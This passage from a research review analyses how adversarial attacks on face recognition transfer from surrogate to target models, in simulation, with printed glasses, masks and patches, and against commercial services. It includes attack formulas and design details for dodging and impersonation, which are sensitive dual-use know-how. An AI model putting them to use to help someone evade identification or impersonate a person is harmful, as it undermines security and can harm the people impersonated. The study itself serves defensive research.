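Zhou and colleagues also attacked a version of each model hardened by adversarial training, that is, by training on attacked images. This introduces a mismatch in training method even when surrogate and target have the same architecture. FIM's success rates on the hardened targets were much lower:

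| Surrogate | Hardened IR152 | Hardened IRSE50 | Hardened FaceNet | Hardened MobileFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | **18.3** | 12.1 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| IRSE50 | 10.5 | **21.6** | 5.1 | 9.5 |
| FaceNet | 7.2 | 8.2 | **13.0** | 4.4 |
| MobileFace | 3.3 | 5.4 | 2.4 | **12.0** |

Images made on IR152 fooled the hardened IR152 18.3% of the time, less than half their success rate on the ordinary IRSE50. A shared architecture can therefore matter less than a shared way of training. Part of that difference arises because hardened models are more difficult to fool whichever surrogate is used. The other three surrogates averaged 18.1% on the ordinary IR152 and 7.0% on the hardened one (calculated averages).

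Comparing surrogates within a column avoids this problem because the target stays the same. In all four columns, the surrogate with the target's own architecture performed best. These surrogates averaged 16.2%, against 6.4% for the rest (arithmetic). They also came first in every column on LFW.

This is the benchmark's best evidence that architecture matters, but it may have the same flaw as FACESEC. The hardened models come from *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition with Beneficial Perturbation* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2022), and the 2024 paper does not explain how they were trained. If each started from the weights of its ordinary counterpart, the bold figures reflect shared weights as well as a shared architecture.

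Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *STYLEAT*, provide a case in which the starting weights are known. They took a public convolutional network called RepVGG and hardened it by training it further on edited and attacked faces. They then tried to dodge both versions with DiffPrivate, an attack that uses an image generator to alter a face. These are the success rates at the largest edit size on LFW, calculated from the accuracy that remained:

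| Attack made on | Tested on | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original RepVGG | Original RepVGG | 62% |
| Hardened RepVGG | Hardened RepVGG | 50% |
| Original RepVGG | Hardened RepVGG | 11% |

The hardened network was still fairly easy to fool with images made specifically for it. It resisted the transferred images mostly because it differed from the surrogate, even though both had the same architecture and starting weights. A shared checkpoint evidently does not guarantee transfer if the target's later training changes which features it relies on.

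### Diverse Parameters Augmentation

Zhou and colleagues' own attack, Diverse Parameters Augmentation (DPA), varies the weights of one surrogate while keeping its architecture, in an attempt to make it behave like many surrogates.

The attacker trains the surrogate twice on BUPT-Balancedface, another set of face photographs, starting once from the model's released weights and once from random weights. Both runs need a new final classification layer, because publishers of face recognition models often leave that layer out. Each run lasts 35 passes through the data, and the attacker saves a copy after the first pass, every fifth pass after that, and the last pass. Applying the paper's formula gives 17 versions, including the original model.

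The attacker then makes each version harder to fool while crafting the image. In every round after the first, the attack slightly shifts the numbers inside selected convolutional layers in the direction that works against the impersonation. If $\omega$ is the output of such a layer, the shift is

$$\omega \leftarrow \omega + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{\omega} L_{t-1}\right)$$

where $L_{t-1}$ is the attack's loss in the previous round and $\eta$ is a small step. The image has to overcome this resistance, so it is less likely to depend on a weakness of one particular version. The idea comes from the 2022 paper, whose authors reuse the previous round's gradients to avoid an extra calculation. Finally, the attacker averages the loss over all the versions,

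$$L_t = \frac{1}{g}\sum_{i=1}^{g}\left\lVert \phi\big(H_i(T(x_t))\big) - \phi\big(F_i(x_{\text{target}})\big)\right\rVert$$

and changes the pixels to reduce it. Here $g$ is the number of versions, $F_i$ is one of them, $H_i$ is the same version with the shifts added, $T$ is a transformation of the image, and $\phi$ scales an embedding to length one.

Zhou and colleagues tested the components on LFW with MobileFace as the surrogate:

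| Versions attacked | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet | Hardened targets, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model only | 5.3% | 73.4% | 7.5% | 5.2% |
| Original and the final copy from each run | 20.3% | 86.7% | 33.6% | 17.8% |
| All saved versions | 35.9% | 91.3% | 67.9% | 32.9% |
| All saved versions, made harder to fool | 67.7% | 98.2% | 90.8% | 59.0% |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of starting weights. They found that copies from both runs together transferred better than copies from the pretrained run alone, but using both runs also increased the number of copies. The extra training also used new photographs. The experiment shows that one architecture can support much stronger transfer than its released weights provide, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from random starting weights, new data or the larger number of copies.

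Zhou and colleagues compared their results with those of an older method, LGV. It also trains the surrogate further, but only from its released weights, and attacks one randomly chosen copy in each round. Starting from MobileFace, LGV fooled FaceNet 15.7% of the time, twice as often as FIM did, but it fooled IRSE50 only 19.6% of the time, compared with FIM's 73.4%. Further training may have erased whatever the released MobileFace had in common with IRSE50. Zhou and colleagues instead blame the instability of switching between copies, which could explain some of the drop on IRSE50 but does not easily explain the gain on FaceNet.

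On CelebA-HQ, the full DPA attack raised the success rate for every surrogate-target pair. The last two columns show the difference, in percentage points, between each surrogate's highest and lowest success rates across targets, calculated from the rates in the table.

| Surrogate | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet | MobileFace | Gap under FIM | Gap under DPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | – | 98.0 | 82.4 | 95.1 | 26.6 | 15.6 |
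| IRSE50 | 68.9 | – | 81.7 | 98.0 | 64.3 | 29.1 |
| FaceNet | 35.5 | 56.9 | – | 58.7 | 6.9 | 23.2 |
| MobileFace | 59.6 | 97.2 | 83.5 | – | 61.8 | 37.6 |

The gap shrank for three surrogates, partly because their best pairs had little room to improve. IR152 improved the most, from 12.6% to 95.1% against MobileFace. The gap grew for FaceNet because it had been a poor surrogate for every target under FIM.

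The mismatch in training method was harder to overcome. With IR152 as the surrogate, DPA reached 98.0% on the ordinary IRSE50 but only 53.5% on the hardened IR152, so the difference between those two targets grew from 21 to 45 points. Surrogates that shared the hardened target's architecture still did better against it, averaging 52.0% compared with 39.8% for the others (arithmetic). This lead is slightly larger in points than under FIM, but much smaller in proportion.

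### A transformer among convolutional networks

All four benchmark models are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image and build larger patterns from the results. A vision transformer instead divides the image into patches and learns how strongly each patch should influence the others. Convolutional networks and vision transformers differ more in design than IR152 and MobileFace do.

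Shapira and colleagues included the Swin Transformer in a set of seven models with weights from the public toolbox FaceX-Zoo. The models all appear to have been trained originally on MS-Celeb-1M, which makes this set better suited than the four-model benchmark to studying the effect of architecture. The researchers tested dodging attacks at a false acceptance rate of 0.01.

On LFW, DiffPrivate succeeded against the Swin Transformer in about 51% of attempts when crafted on that model, but in only 3% to 10% when crafted on the convolutional networks (rates calculated from the accuracies). Shared training data did little to help the attack transfer from the convolutional networks to the transformer.

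Shapira and colleagues take this as a sign that DiffPrivate is tied to the surrogate's architecture, but their other figures make it less clear that the transformer is a special case. The transformer's accuracy was 41 to 48 points higher under transferred attacks than under white-box ones, which is within the typical range of 20 to 60 points across the whole set. DiffPrivate images also often transferred badly between two convolutional networks.

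The choice of attack mattered at least as much. Shapira and colleagues' own method, BoundStyle, changes broad features of a face image, such as age, pose and lighting. They scored each attack by dividing its success on other models by its success on the surrogate, so 1 means no loss in transfer. On LFW, BoundStyle scored 0.76 and DiffPrivate 0.43. DiffPrivate also adds faint pixel patterns, and ordinary image compression weakens it considerably, which suggests that much of its effect comes from these patterns. Such patterns may be more specific to one network than visible changes in age or pose.

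But at the largest edit size, BoundStyle also often stops people from recognising the face. In a study with 181 participants, accuracy was about 85% on unaltered pairs and 33% on pairs with a BoundStyle edit. If the edited face looks like someone else, that could explain why every model rejects it, whatever its architecture.

### What an average over the benchmark can show

An average over the four ordinary models cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of training data, because no two of them differ only in training set. Some pairs may well share training data and differ in architecture, but nobody can tell which without training records. Adding more attacks or test photographs would not solve either problem.

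The average also depends heavily on one pair, MobileFace and IRSE50. Under FIM, MobileFace's average success rate as a surrogate falls from 28.1% to 7.6% when IRSE50 is excluded, and IRSE50's falls from 44.3% to 26.3% when MobileFace is excluded (calculated from the reported rates). Stronger attacks push this pair close to 100%, where differences between the attacks no longer show. With diverse inputs, for example, the success rate from MobileFace to IRSE50 reaches 97.0%, which is 0.2 percentage points below DPA.

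Tests that combine surrogates have a related problem. Yin and colleagues train their attack on three of the four models and test it on the fourth. When the target is MobileFace, the surrogates include IRSE50, and vice versa. Although the attack is nominally black-box, the results on these two targets apply to an attacker who happens to have a model closely related to the target.

Comparisons between two attacks are more reliable, as long as both use the same surrogate, target and threshold, because the undocumented similarities are then the same for both. With MobileFace as the surrogate and IR152 as the target, DPA reaches 59.6% compared with FIM's 7.2%, a real improvement on a difficult pair. Pairs like this are a better guide than the average for an attacker who has no reason to think the surrogate resembles the target.

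## Printed patches, glasses and masks in front of a camera

The attacks in the four-model benchmark exist only as image files. In a physical attack, printing, lighting, head movement and the camera also alter the image that reaches the recognition model. If the attack fails, the surrogate may have been a poor match for the target, these changes may have weakened the pattern, or both.

Five trials tested a photographed pattern on a model other than its surrogate. The pattern had some effect in all five, so attacks can still transfer when a camera captures the pattern. But none of the trials compares how shared architecture and shared training data affect transfer.

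Of the two recent trials, *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* used a forehead patch. In the other, *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) had volunteers hold a phone screen near the mouth. Among the older trials, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) tested printed glasses in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Komkov and Petiushko (2019) tested a sticker on a hat in *AdvHat*, and Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021) tested patterned face masks in *Adversarial Mask*.

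| Object | Surrogate | Target | What they shared | People on camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead patch | ArcFace model (ResNet-100) | FaceNet | Not the architecture; training sets not stated | 10 |
| Phone screen | ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace models together | Commercial camera | Unknown | 5 |
| Glasses | VGG or OpenFace | The other of the two | The people learned in the last stage of training | 3 |
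| Hat sticker | ArcFace model (100 layers) | Other public models | Neither factor | 10 |
| Mask | ArcFace model (ResNet-100) | Other ResNet models | Basic design; training sets not stated | 30 |

### A forehead patch that worked better on the target

The researchers built up the grey forehead patch, GaP (Gaussian Patch), using only the similarity scores of an ArcFace model, then tried it on a FaceNet model they had not queried. In simulation, an attack counted as successful if it pushed the similarity below the model's threshold.

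In the camera trial, ten people wore the printed patch and walked towards the camera for 60 seconds, once indoors and once in daylight. The researchers added ten reference photographs of each person to a database of LFW or CelebA faces and counted the video frames that the model matched to the wrong person.

| Test | ArcFace (surrogate) | FaceNet (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, LFW | 80.7% | 86.4% |
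| Simulation, CelebA | 69.0% | 86.9% |
| Camera, LFW database, indoors | 63.4% | 92.0% |
| Camera, LFW database, outdoors | 65.5% | 96.0% |
| Camera, CelebA database, indoors | 66.6% | 99.1% |
| Camera, CelebA database, outdoors | 71.6% | 99.4% |

The patch fooled FaceNet more often than its own surrogate in every test. This is more likely because this FaceNet model is easily confused by anything on the forehead than because the mismatch between the models helped the attacker. In simulation on LFW, a plain rectangle fooled FaceNet 15.9% of the time, and a piece of a stranger's forehead fooled it 68.2% of the time. The same two controls fooled ArcFace 2.3% and 5.7% of the time.

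The patch's success rate exceeded that of the control, a stranger's forehead, by 75 percentage points on ArcFace and 18 on FaceNet. The patch had less room to beat the control on FaceNet, which the control already fooled two times in three. Even so, the optimised pattern was probably much less effective on FaceNet than on ArcFace, and FaceNet's general weakness hid this. A colour version of the patch fooled ArcFace 70.1% of the time. It fooled FaceNet only 58.2% of the time, less often than the stranger's forehead did.

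The camera trial had no such controls. It does not show how often FaceNet misidentified the ten people with a bare forehead or a blank patch, so the rates of 92% to 99% cannot be attributed to the pattern alone. These rates also measure something different from the simulated rates, because a wrong match depends on how closely some stranger in the database resembles the wearer. ArcFace's fall from 80.7% to about 64% on LFW could therefore be due to the camera or to the change of measure. On CelebA, its rate barely fell.

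### A phone screen and an unknown model

Leonenkova and colleagues crafted their patterns on the three surrogates at once and showed them to a commercial face recognition camera. Five volunteers each received five patterns per method and tried each pattern five times, for a total of 125 trials per method. An attempt succeeded if the camera identified the volunteer as someone else.

The new method succeeded in 56% of trials when it penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels and in 48% when it did not. Three earlier attacks, displayed on the phone in the same way, succeeded in 24% to 28%. The smooth version also did better on both of the other systems Leonenkova and colleagues tested, although they argue that a screen makes smooth patterns less necessary. The difference on the camera amounts to ten trials from five people, so it may be chance.

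A phone near the mouth also hides part of the face. Leonenkova and colleagues state that the person is still correctly detected when the screen is black, white or random, but they don't give a rate. The earlier attacks offer a rough comparison. Their patterns covered the face in a similar way but worked about half as often as the new ones.

Leonenkova and colleagues report no success rates against the three surrogates, either in simulation or on camera, so their trial does not show why 44% of attempts failed. Those attempts might have fooled all three surrogates but failed because the camera's model was too different, or the phone and lens might have ruined the pattern for every model.

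### What printing, light, pose and resolution do to a pattern

Sharif and colleagues measured how printing, light and pose affect a pattern, using glasses worn by three members of their own team.

Printers cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show. Sharif and colleagues scored each pair of glasses by how far its colours were from those their printer could produce. The odds of fooling the model were about a third as high at the worst score as at the best, with pose, lighting and model held fixed. In the mask trial, the same pattern printed on paper and on fabric gave slightly different results, which Zolfi and colleagues attribute to the printer's limited accuracy on fabric.

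Lighting also changes the colours. Sharif and colleagues varied it from about 110 to 850 lux, roughly from a dim corridor to a bright shop. Glasses designed to account for these changes fooled the surrogate they were designed on in 96% of frames on average. For one researcher, the average fell from 88% to 40% when the design ignored lighting, although the drop was only marginally significant because there were so few attacks.

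The effect of pose depended on the model. For the VGG models, each degree the wearer turned sideways or tilted up or down multiplied the odds of success by 0.94, so ten degrees roughly halved them. For the OpenFace models, tilting the head up or down by ten degrees tripled the odds. The same camera angle can therefore weaken an attack on one model and strengthen it on another.

Komkov and Petiushko photographed four people in different head positions and lighting. Their hat sticker worked best when the wearer leaned forward. It became steadily less effective as the wearer's head came up, because the sticker then took up less of the picture.

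The camera limits how much detail is captured, and the software removes more when it shrinks the face to the model's input size. That size is 224 by 224 pixels for VGG, 112 by 112 for the ArcFace models in these trials and 96 by 96 for OpenFace. Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, so a pattern that depends on fine detail at VGG's resolution may almost disappear at OpenFace's. A difference in image size may therefore explain part of what looks like an architectural mismatch, as in Ulixes. None of the five trials reports results for more than one camera resolution.

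Designers try to anticipate these changes by optimising the pattern over many altered photographs instead of one. Zolfi and colleagues solve

$$\min_{P}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta,x}\left[\cos\big(f(R_\theta(P,x)),\,e_x\big)\right] + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(P)$$

where $P$ is the pattern, $R_\theta$ draws it on the photograph $x$ with a random shift, rotation and change of light, $f$ computes the embedding, and $e_x$ is the wearer's stored embedding. The last term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth patterns that survive printing and shrinking. (Their full version rescales the first term and can average it over several surrogates.) A pattern designed in this way differs from one made for a single image file, and it may also transfer differently.

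### Separating the camera's share from the surrogate's

An attack can become less successful on camera even when the surrogate and target are the same model. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) introduced adversarial glasses, and the 2018 study retested that method on four models. In simulation, without requiring printable colours, the glasses fooled all four models every time. When printed and worn, they fooled the same models in 67% of frames on average, and for one of the three wearers they never fooled three of the four models. A researcher who tested the printed glasses only on a different target model could easily have blamed the surrogate for these failures.

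To separate the two causes, an experiment needs four success rates. Let $D_S$ and $D_T$ be the rates in simulation on the surrogate and the target, and $C_S$ and $C_T$ the rates on camera. The total loss can then be divided in two ways:

$$D_S - C_T = (D_S - D_T) + (D_T - C_T) = (D_S - C_S) + (C_S - C_T)$$

The first division measures mismatch in simulation and then the camera's effect on the target. The second measures the camera's effect on the surrogate and then mismatch on camera. The two divisions agree only if the camera reduces the attack's success by the same number of points on both models.

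The 2018 glasses trial reports all four rates for dodging. Sharif and colleagues trained small classifiers on top of two public networks, VGG and OpenFace, to recognise either 10 or 143 people, with about 40 photographs of each person. The VGG and OpenFace classifiers of each size learned the same people, probably from the same photographs, but the underlying networks had different architectures and had earlier been trained separately. This resembles FACESEC's condition in which only the last training set was shared.

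For the simulated tests, Sharif and colleagues used three photographs per person, with 20 people for the large classifiers and 10 for the small ones. For the camera tests, they recorded about 75 usable frames per attack as three wearers moved their heads, then ran those frames through the other model. In the next table, the camera rates on the surrogate are arithmetic averages over the three wearers.

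| Surrogate and target | Simulation, surrogate | Simulation, target | Camera, surrogate | Camera, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG to OpenFace, 143 people | 100% | 88.3% | 99.3% | 51.8% |
| OpenFace to VGG, 143 people | 100% | 11.7% | 99.0% | 19.9% |
| VGG to OpenFace, 10 people | 100% | 63.3% | 97.7% | 43.8% |
| OpenFace to VGG, 10 people | 100% | 10.0% | 93.7% | 27.8% |

In the first row, success falls from 100% for simulated glasses on the surrogate to 51.8% for real glasses on the target, a loss of 48.2 points. The table below divides it in both ways (arithmetic):

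| Order of the comparison | Loss from mismatch | Loss from camera |
|---|---|---|
| Change the model first, then use the camera | 11.7 points | 36.5 points |
| Use the camera first, then change the model | 47.5 points | 0.7 points |

Changing the model and using the camera each reduced the attack's success only slightly on their own. If the two losses simply added up, about 88% of the frames should have fooled the target, but only about half did. A plausible reason is that the pattern fools the target by a smaller margin than it fools the surrogate. Sharif and colleagues kept optimising the glasses until the surrogate gave the wearer's real identity a probability below 0.5% on average, or until training ended. The pattern can therefore lose much of its effect to printing and head movement and still fool the surrogate. It may only just fool the target, so slight damage would be enough for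 the target to identify the wearer correctly.

Neither a transfer test on image files nor a camera test on the surrogate would have predicted this result. The small classifiers show the same pattern more weakly. Their total loss was 56.2 points. The camera accounts for 19.5 of those points on the target but only 2.3 on the surrogate.

The split is approximate because the simulated and printed glasses had different patterns and were worn by different people. Each printed pattern was made from many photographs of the wearer, and each simulated one from a single photograph. The success criteria for dodging also differed. In simulation, the surrogate had to give the correct identity a probability below 1%, while on camera any wrong answer counted. If the simulated transfer rates followed the stricter rule, the camera reduced transfer by more than calculated. The camera rates on the target include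 only frames that had already fooled the surrogate, but this hardly affects the first row, where nearly all frames had. Three wearers are also a very small sample, however many frames each supplied.

The reverse direction shows how much these differences can matter. Glasses made on OpenFace fooled VGG more often on camera than in simulation, by 8 points for the large classifiers and 18 for the small ones. The camera probably didn't improve the pattern, but designing the glasses over many photographs may have made them less dependent on one image, which would help them transfer. Simulated glasses designed to work for many people transferred from OpenFace to VGG 26% of the time, which fits this explanation, although each person had ten pairs to try.

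Similarity between the two networks cannot explain why VGG's glasses fooled OpenFace so much more often than the reverse. Part of the reason is that the large OpenFace classifier was only 86% accurate on ordinary photographs. Glasses with no adversarial pattern dodged it 22% of the time, compared with 5% for the large VGG classifier. Subtracting those rates from the simulated ones still leaves 66 points for VGG's glasses against OpenFace and 7 for the reverse, so VGG also seems to have been the better surrogate, as some of Zhong and Deng's networks were.

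### Masks across depths and losses

In simulation, Zolfi and colleagues tested their mask on networks that differed from the surrogate in one known respect at a time. Their nine models were all ResNets with 18 to 100 layers, trained with the ArcFace, CosFace or MagFace loss. All three losses train a network to separate people by the angles between their embeddings. The figures below are average similarities between the masked face and the wearer's stored embedding, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

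| Mask made on | Tested on | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 layers, ArcFace | The same model | About 0.1 |
| 100 layers, ArcFace | 50 layers, ArcFace | 0.168 |
| 100 layers, ArcFace | 34 layers, ArcFace | 0.182 |
| 100 layers, ArcFace | 18 layers, ArcFace | 0.282 |
| 100 layers, MagFace | The same model | 0.065 |
| 100 layers, MagFace | 100 layers, CosFace | 0.2 |
| 100 layers, MagFace | 100 layers, ArcFace | 0.255 |

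The mask became less effective as the target's depth differed more from the surrogate's, which suggests that similar architectures help transfer even within one family. Changing the loss function weakened the MagFace mask about as much as the larger changes in depth weakened the ArcFace mask. But all these reductions were small compared with the effect of the adversarial pattern itself, since ordinary masks left the similarity at about 0.55 on the 100-layer ArcFace model.

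Zolfi and colleagues also report good transfer "across datasets", meaning that they designed the mask on one set of photographs and tested it on another. The face recognition model stayed the same, so this result does not test the effect of shared training data.

For the camera trial, 30 people walked down a corridor once with each mask and once without a mask. The system used the surrogate, the 100-layer ArcFace model, with a threshold set for a false acceptance rate of 1%.

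| Worn on camera | Frames in which the system recognised the wearer |
|---|---|
| No mask | 74.8% |
| Plain blue mask | 53.0% |
| Mask with random colours | 54.8% |
| Mask showing a stranger's lower face, male or female | 30.9% or 28.4% |
| Adversarial mask, fabric | 5.7% |
| Adversarial mask, paper | 4.6% |

Here the controls were filmed with the same camera, unlike in the forehead patch trial or FACESEC's simulated masks. Covering the face lowered recognition by about 22 points, printing a stranger's face on the mask lowered it by another 22 to 25, and the optimised pattern lowered it by a further 23 to 26 (calculated differences). When a person counted as identified if recognised in seven of ten frames, the fabric mask hid 29 of the 30 people, and no control hid more than five.

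These rates come from a white-box attack. Zolfi and colleagues also ran the recorded faces through other models and report a similar effect, but they give those results only in a chart, so the four-rate calculation is not possible here.

The threshold may also make the effect of a mismatch between models harder to detect. The camera system required a similarity of at least 0.38 to recognise someone, and the average similarities in simulation were well below that even for the worst-matched models. This comparison is rough because each model would need its own threshold. But a mask could lose much of its strength on another model and still prevent almost everyone from being recognised, so the loss would not be visible in the number of people recognised.

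This may be why accessories seem to transfer so differently across studies. FACESEC's simulated glasses and stickers rarely fooled closed-set models with a different architecture, whereas a mask that starts far below the threshold can lose some of its effect and still work.

### The hat sticker and the missing comparison

Komkov and Petiushko photographed ten people, aged 5 to 36, first in a plain hat and then with an adversarial sticker on it. Instead of applying a threshold, they measured how far the similarity to an ordinary photograph fell. On the surrogate, it fell by more than 0.5 for eight of the ten. The two exceptions were children, whose similarity was lower to begin with.

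Komkov and Petiushko then ran the same photographs through other public models, which they describe as differing from the surrogate in architecture, loss and training data. The sticker still lowered the similarity, but by less. Because every model received the same photographs, printing and lighting cannot account for the difference. The mismatch between models probably explains it, though models also spread their similarity scores differently. Komkov and Petiushko chart the drops in similarity without listing rates, and they report no simulated results, so their trial isolates the effect of mismatch on camera but does not measure how much the camera itself weakens the attack.

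None of the five trials tested the same printed pattern on both a model that shared only the surrogate's architecture and a model that shared only its training data. The glasses trial comes closest, but its models shared only the last stage of training, and it had no surrogate with the target's architecture for comparison. All five trials tested transfer only for dodging, so they don't show whether someone wearing such an object can impersonate a chosen person on a model other than the surrogate.

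The missing comparison would need little extra filming. Researchers could record people wearing a pattern made on one FaceNet model, then run the same frames through a retrained copy of that model, a FaceNet trained on other photographs, and two networks unrelated to FaceNet, one trained on each set of photographs. Adding the same pattern digitally to photographs of the same people would give the simulated transfer rates. Without such a trial, FACESEC's finding that architecture matters more than training data for glasses and stickers is supported only by simulation.

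## Commercial systems whose architecture and data are both unknown

Companies that sell face recognition rarely publish their network designs or training photographs. Researchers can test attacks made with different surrogates on such a system, but they can't tell how closely any surrogate resembles it. Attacks have still often transferred to commercial systems, and surrogates trained on more photographs have generally done better. Failures are harder to interpret, because a strict threshold, image processing or a hidden defence can stop an attack just as a dissimilar network can.

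### Architecture and data size in the laboratory

In *Query-Free Attacks on Industry-Grade Face Recognition Systems under Resource Constraints*, Tang, Wang and Zhang (2018) measured transfer among their own networks before attacking four commercial systems. Their attacker sends the target no queries but knows its architecture family and rough depth from the company's publications. The attacker mainly lacks data.

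The photographs came from MegaFace Challenge 2, a public collection of more than 4 million photographs of 672,000 people. In each test, Tang and colleagues attacked four surrogates of one architecture at once. No two networks shared training photographs, except those of the people involved in the attacks. The targets were closed-set classifiers, and an impersonation counted as successful if the target assigned the imitated person a probability above 0.5.

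To compare architectures, they trained every network on 600,000 photographs. These are the impersonation rates in percent:

| Surrogates | ResNet-101 target | GoogLeNet target | VGG-16 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | **24.6** | 20.2 | 20.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 16.5 | **23.1** | 18.5 |
| VGG-16 | 17.0 | 18.1 | **22.3** |

Surrogates with the target's architecture did best in every column, but their arithmetic mean was only 23.3%, compared with 18.4% for the others. Each rate is based on 600 pairs of photographs, so the leads on GoogLeNet and VGG-16 could be due to chance. Dodging succeeded at least 93% of the time regardless of architecture.

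FACESEC found a much larger gain for PGD impersonation, from 0.16 to 0.58, but its same-architecture surrogates apparently shared the target's starting weights. Tang and colleagues describe their surrogates as independently trained and mention no common checkpoint. Their small gain adds to the suspicion that shared starting weights produced much of FACESEC's gain, although the two studies used different attacks and networks.

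Depth mattered too. ResNet-50 surrogates fooled the ResNet-101 target 16.8% of the time, no more often than the unrelated architectures did.

Tang and colleagues then varied the amount of training data. The targets were trained on 1.9 million photographs, and each surrogate had the same architecture as its target. The rates below are arithmetic averages over the three architectures.

| Photographs used to train each surrogate | Dodging | Impersonation |
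|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 97.9% | 24.4% |
| 600,000 | 79.1% | 16.7% |
| 60,000 | 32.9% | 6.2% |

They conclude that the size of the training set affects transfer more than the architecture does. That is true of the range they tested, where the largest set was about 32 times the size of the smallest. The experiment shows that a network trained on more photographs makes a better surrogate, which fits most of Zhong and Deng's results. It does not measure the effect of sharing data, because the surrogate and target were trained on different photographs in every row.

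The target's training set also affected transfer. Attacks made with ResNet-101 surrogates trained on 60,000 photographs succeeded 14.5% of the time against a target trained on 600,000, but 7.1% against one trained on 1.9 million.

### Nearly local linearity

An attacker can't collect as many photographs as a large company, but may have plenty of their own face and the face of the person they want to imitate. Adding copies of those photographs to the surrogates' training set barely helped, raising ResNet-101's impersonation rate from 17.5% to 18.2%. Tang and colleagues therefore looked for a property of well-trained networks that they could teach to a surrogate.

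They found one by blending pairs of photographs pixel by pixel. If $x_a$ and $x_b$ show two different people, a blend is $x^{(\lambda)} = (1-\lambda)x_a + \lambda x_b$, where $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. Nearly local linearity is the claim that a well-trained network satisfies

$$1-\cos\big(R(x^{(\lambda)}),\,R(x_a)\big)\approx\lambda$$

where $R$ gives the embedding. As the picture changes steadily from one person to the other, its cosine distance from the first photograph should grow at the same steady rate.

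Tang and colleagues tested this on 10,000 pairs, with 99 blends of each. For ResNet-101, the typical gap between the average curve and a straight line shrank from 0.028 with 60,000 training photographs to 0.011 with 4 million. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet followed the line less closely but also came closer to it with more data. An average over 10,000 pairs can be straight even if many individual pairs are not. Tang and colleagues also say the property matches human perception, but they measured pixel differences and did not ask people to judge the blends.

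They then trained the surrogates further on blends involving the attacker and the person to imitate, with a penalty for departing from the line. Attacks made with surrogates trained on 600,000 photographs then achieved impersonation 49.8% of the time against the ResNet-101 target, which was trained on 1.9 million. This was almost twice the 25.2% achieved with ordinary surrogates that had as much data as the target, so the extra training must do more than make up for missing photographs.

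Some of the gain may come from a change in the attack. The older attack used identity labels, while the new one reduced the distance between embeddings. That change alone helped impersonation in Zhong and Deng's tests. In another test, which appears to use the same search method for both kinds of surrogate, the extra training raised success from 21.8% to 51.3%, so the extra training probably accounts for most of the improvement. The method may work only for faces, since it lowered impersonation success from 63% to 57% on CIFAR10, which contains pictures of objects.

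### Four commercial systems in 2018

For the commercial tests, Tang and colleagues trained four ResNet-101 surrogates, each on 3 million photographs from the same pool of 4 million. They attacked three online services and a SenseTime product available only to buyers. Each success rate comes from about 100 attempts, judged at the system's own threshold.

| System | Photographs used to train it | Dodging | Impersonation |
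|---|---|---|---|
| ColorReco | Not stated | 98% | 74% |
| FaceVisa | 2 million | 96% | 85% |
| Face++ | 5 million | 95% | 69% |
| SenseTime | More than 20 million | 89% | 62% |

Without the extra training on blends, the rates on SenseTime were 70% for dodging and 11% for impersonation.

Impersonation succeeded less often as the target's training set grew, as expected from the laboratory results. But the thresholds differed, and the gap between Face++ and SenseTime is small enough to be due to chance. The impersonation tests on the online services used only ten pairs of people, with ten pairs of photographs for each.

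Tang and colleagues describe SenseTime's architecture as similar to a ResNet, so it was not entirely unknown. Because they used only ResNets as surrogates, their results do not show whether this similarity helped the attacks transfer.

### Face++ and the surrogate's training set

Zhong and Deng varied the surrogates' training set in their attack on Face++. For each set, they combined three ResNet-50 models trained with different losses and ran their full impersonation attack. The attack included DFANet, which randomly disables parts of the surrogates. Face++ returned thresholds for three false acceptance rates, so they could score the same attack at each rate.

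| Surrogates' training set | Rate of 0.001 | Rate of 0.0001 | Rate of 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | 83.8% | 69.8% | 56.7% |
| VGGFace2 | 88.3% | 80.5% | 71.3% |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 88.4% | 81.7% | 73.7% |

The choice of training set made a difference of less than 5 points at the loosest threshold and 17 points at the strictest. The threshold had a larger effect on the WebFace surrogates, which lost 27 points between the loosest setting and the strictest. VGGFace2 surrogates at the strictest threshold did about as well as WebFace surrogates at the middle one, so comparing those two rates without their thresholds could wrongly suggest that the training sets were equally good.

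At every threshold, the two larger sets produced better surrogates than WebFace. The larger sets were also better against Zhong and Deng's own networks, so this result does not mean that they resemble Face++'s data. The test photographs may again have favoured the larger sets if they were the same ones used in those experiments.

### One set of altered photographs, four services

Zhong and Deng created TALFW, a public version of the LFW photograph set, by altering 4,069 images to make matching pairs look different and non-matching pairs look alike. They used private models that they do not describe, and submitted each pair to each service only once. The table compares accuracy on the original and altered sets, where guessing would score 50%.

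| System | LFW | TALFW |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.5% | 69.3% |
| Microsoft | 98.1% | 70.9% |
| Baidu | 97.7% | 72.1% |
| Face++ | 97.0% | 73.9% |
| The four services combined | 99.7% | 72.3% |
| Public ArcFace model, ResNet-100 | 99.8% | 63.5% |
| Public ArcFace model, MobileNet | 99.4% | 50.8% |

Combining the services improved accuracy on the original photographs, but on the altered ones the combination was less accurate than Face++ alone. The services therefore probably made mistakes on many of the same pairs, even though different companies built them.

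All four services did better on TALFW than the two public ArcFace models. Their networks may have been less similar to the private surrogates, but image processing could produce the same result. Zhong and Deng tested several defences on a ResNet-50 model trained with ArcFace loss:

| Defence | LFW | TALFW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 54.2% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 99.6% | 73.9% |
| Blurring | 99.6% | 78.0% |
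| Adversarial training | 99.6% | 82.2% |

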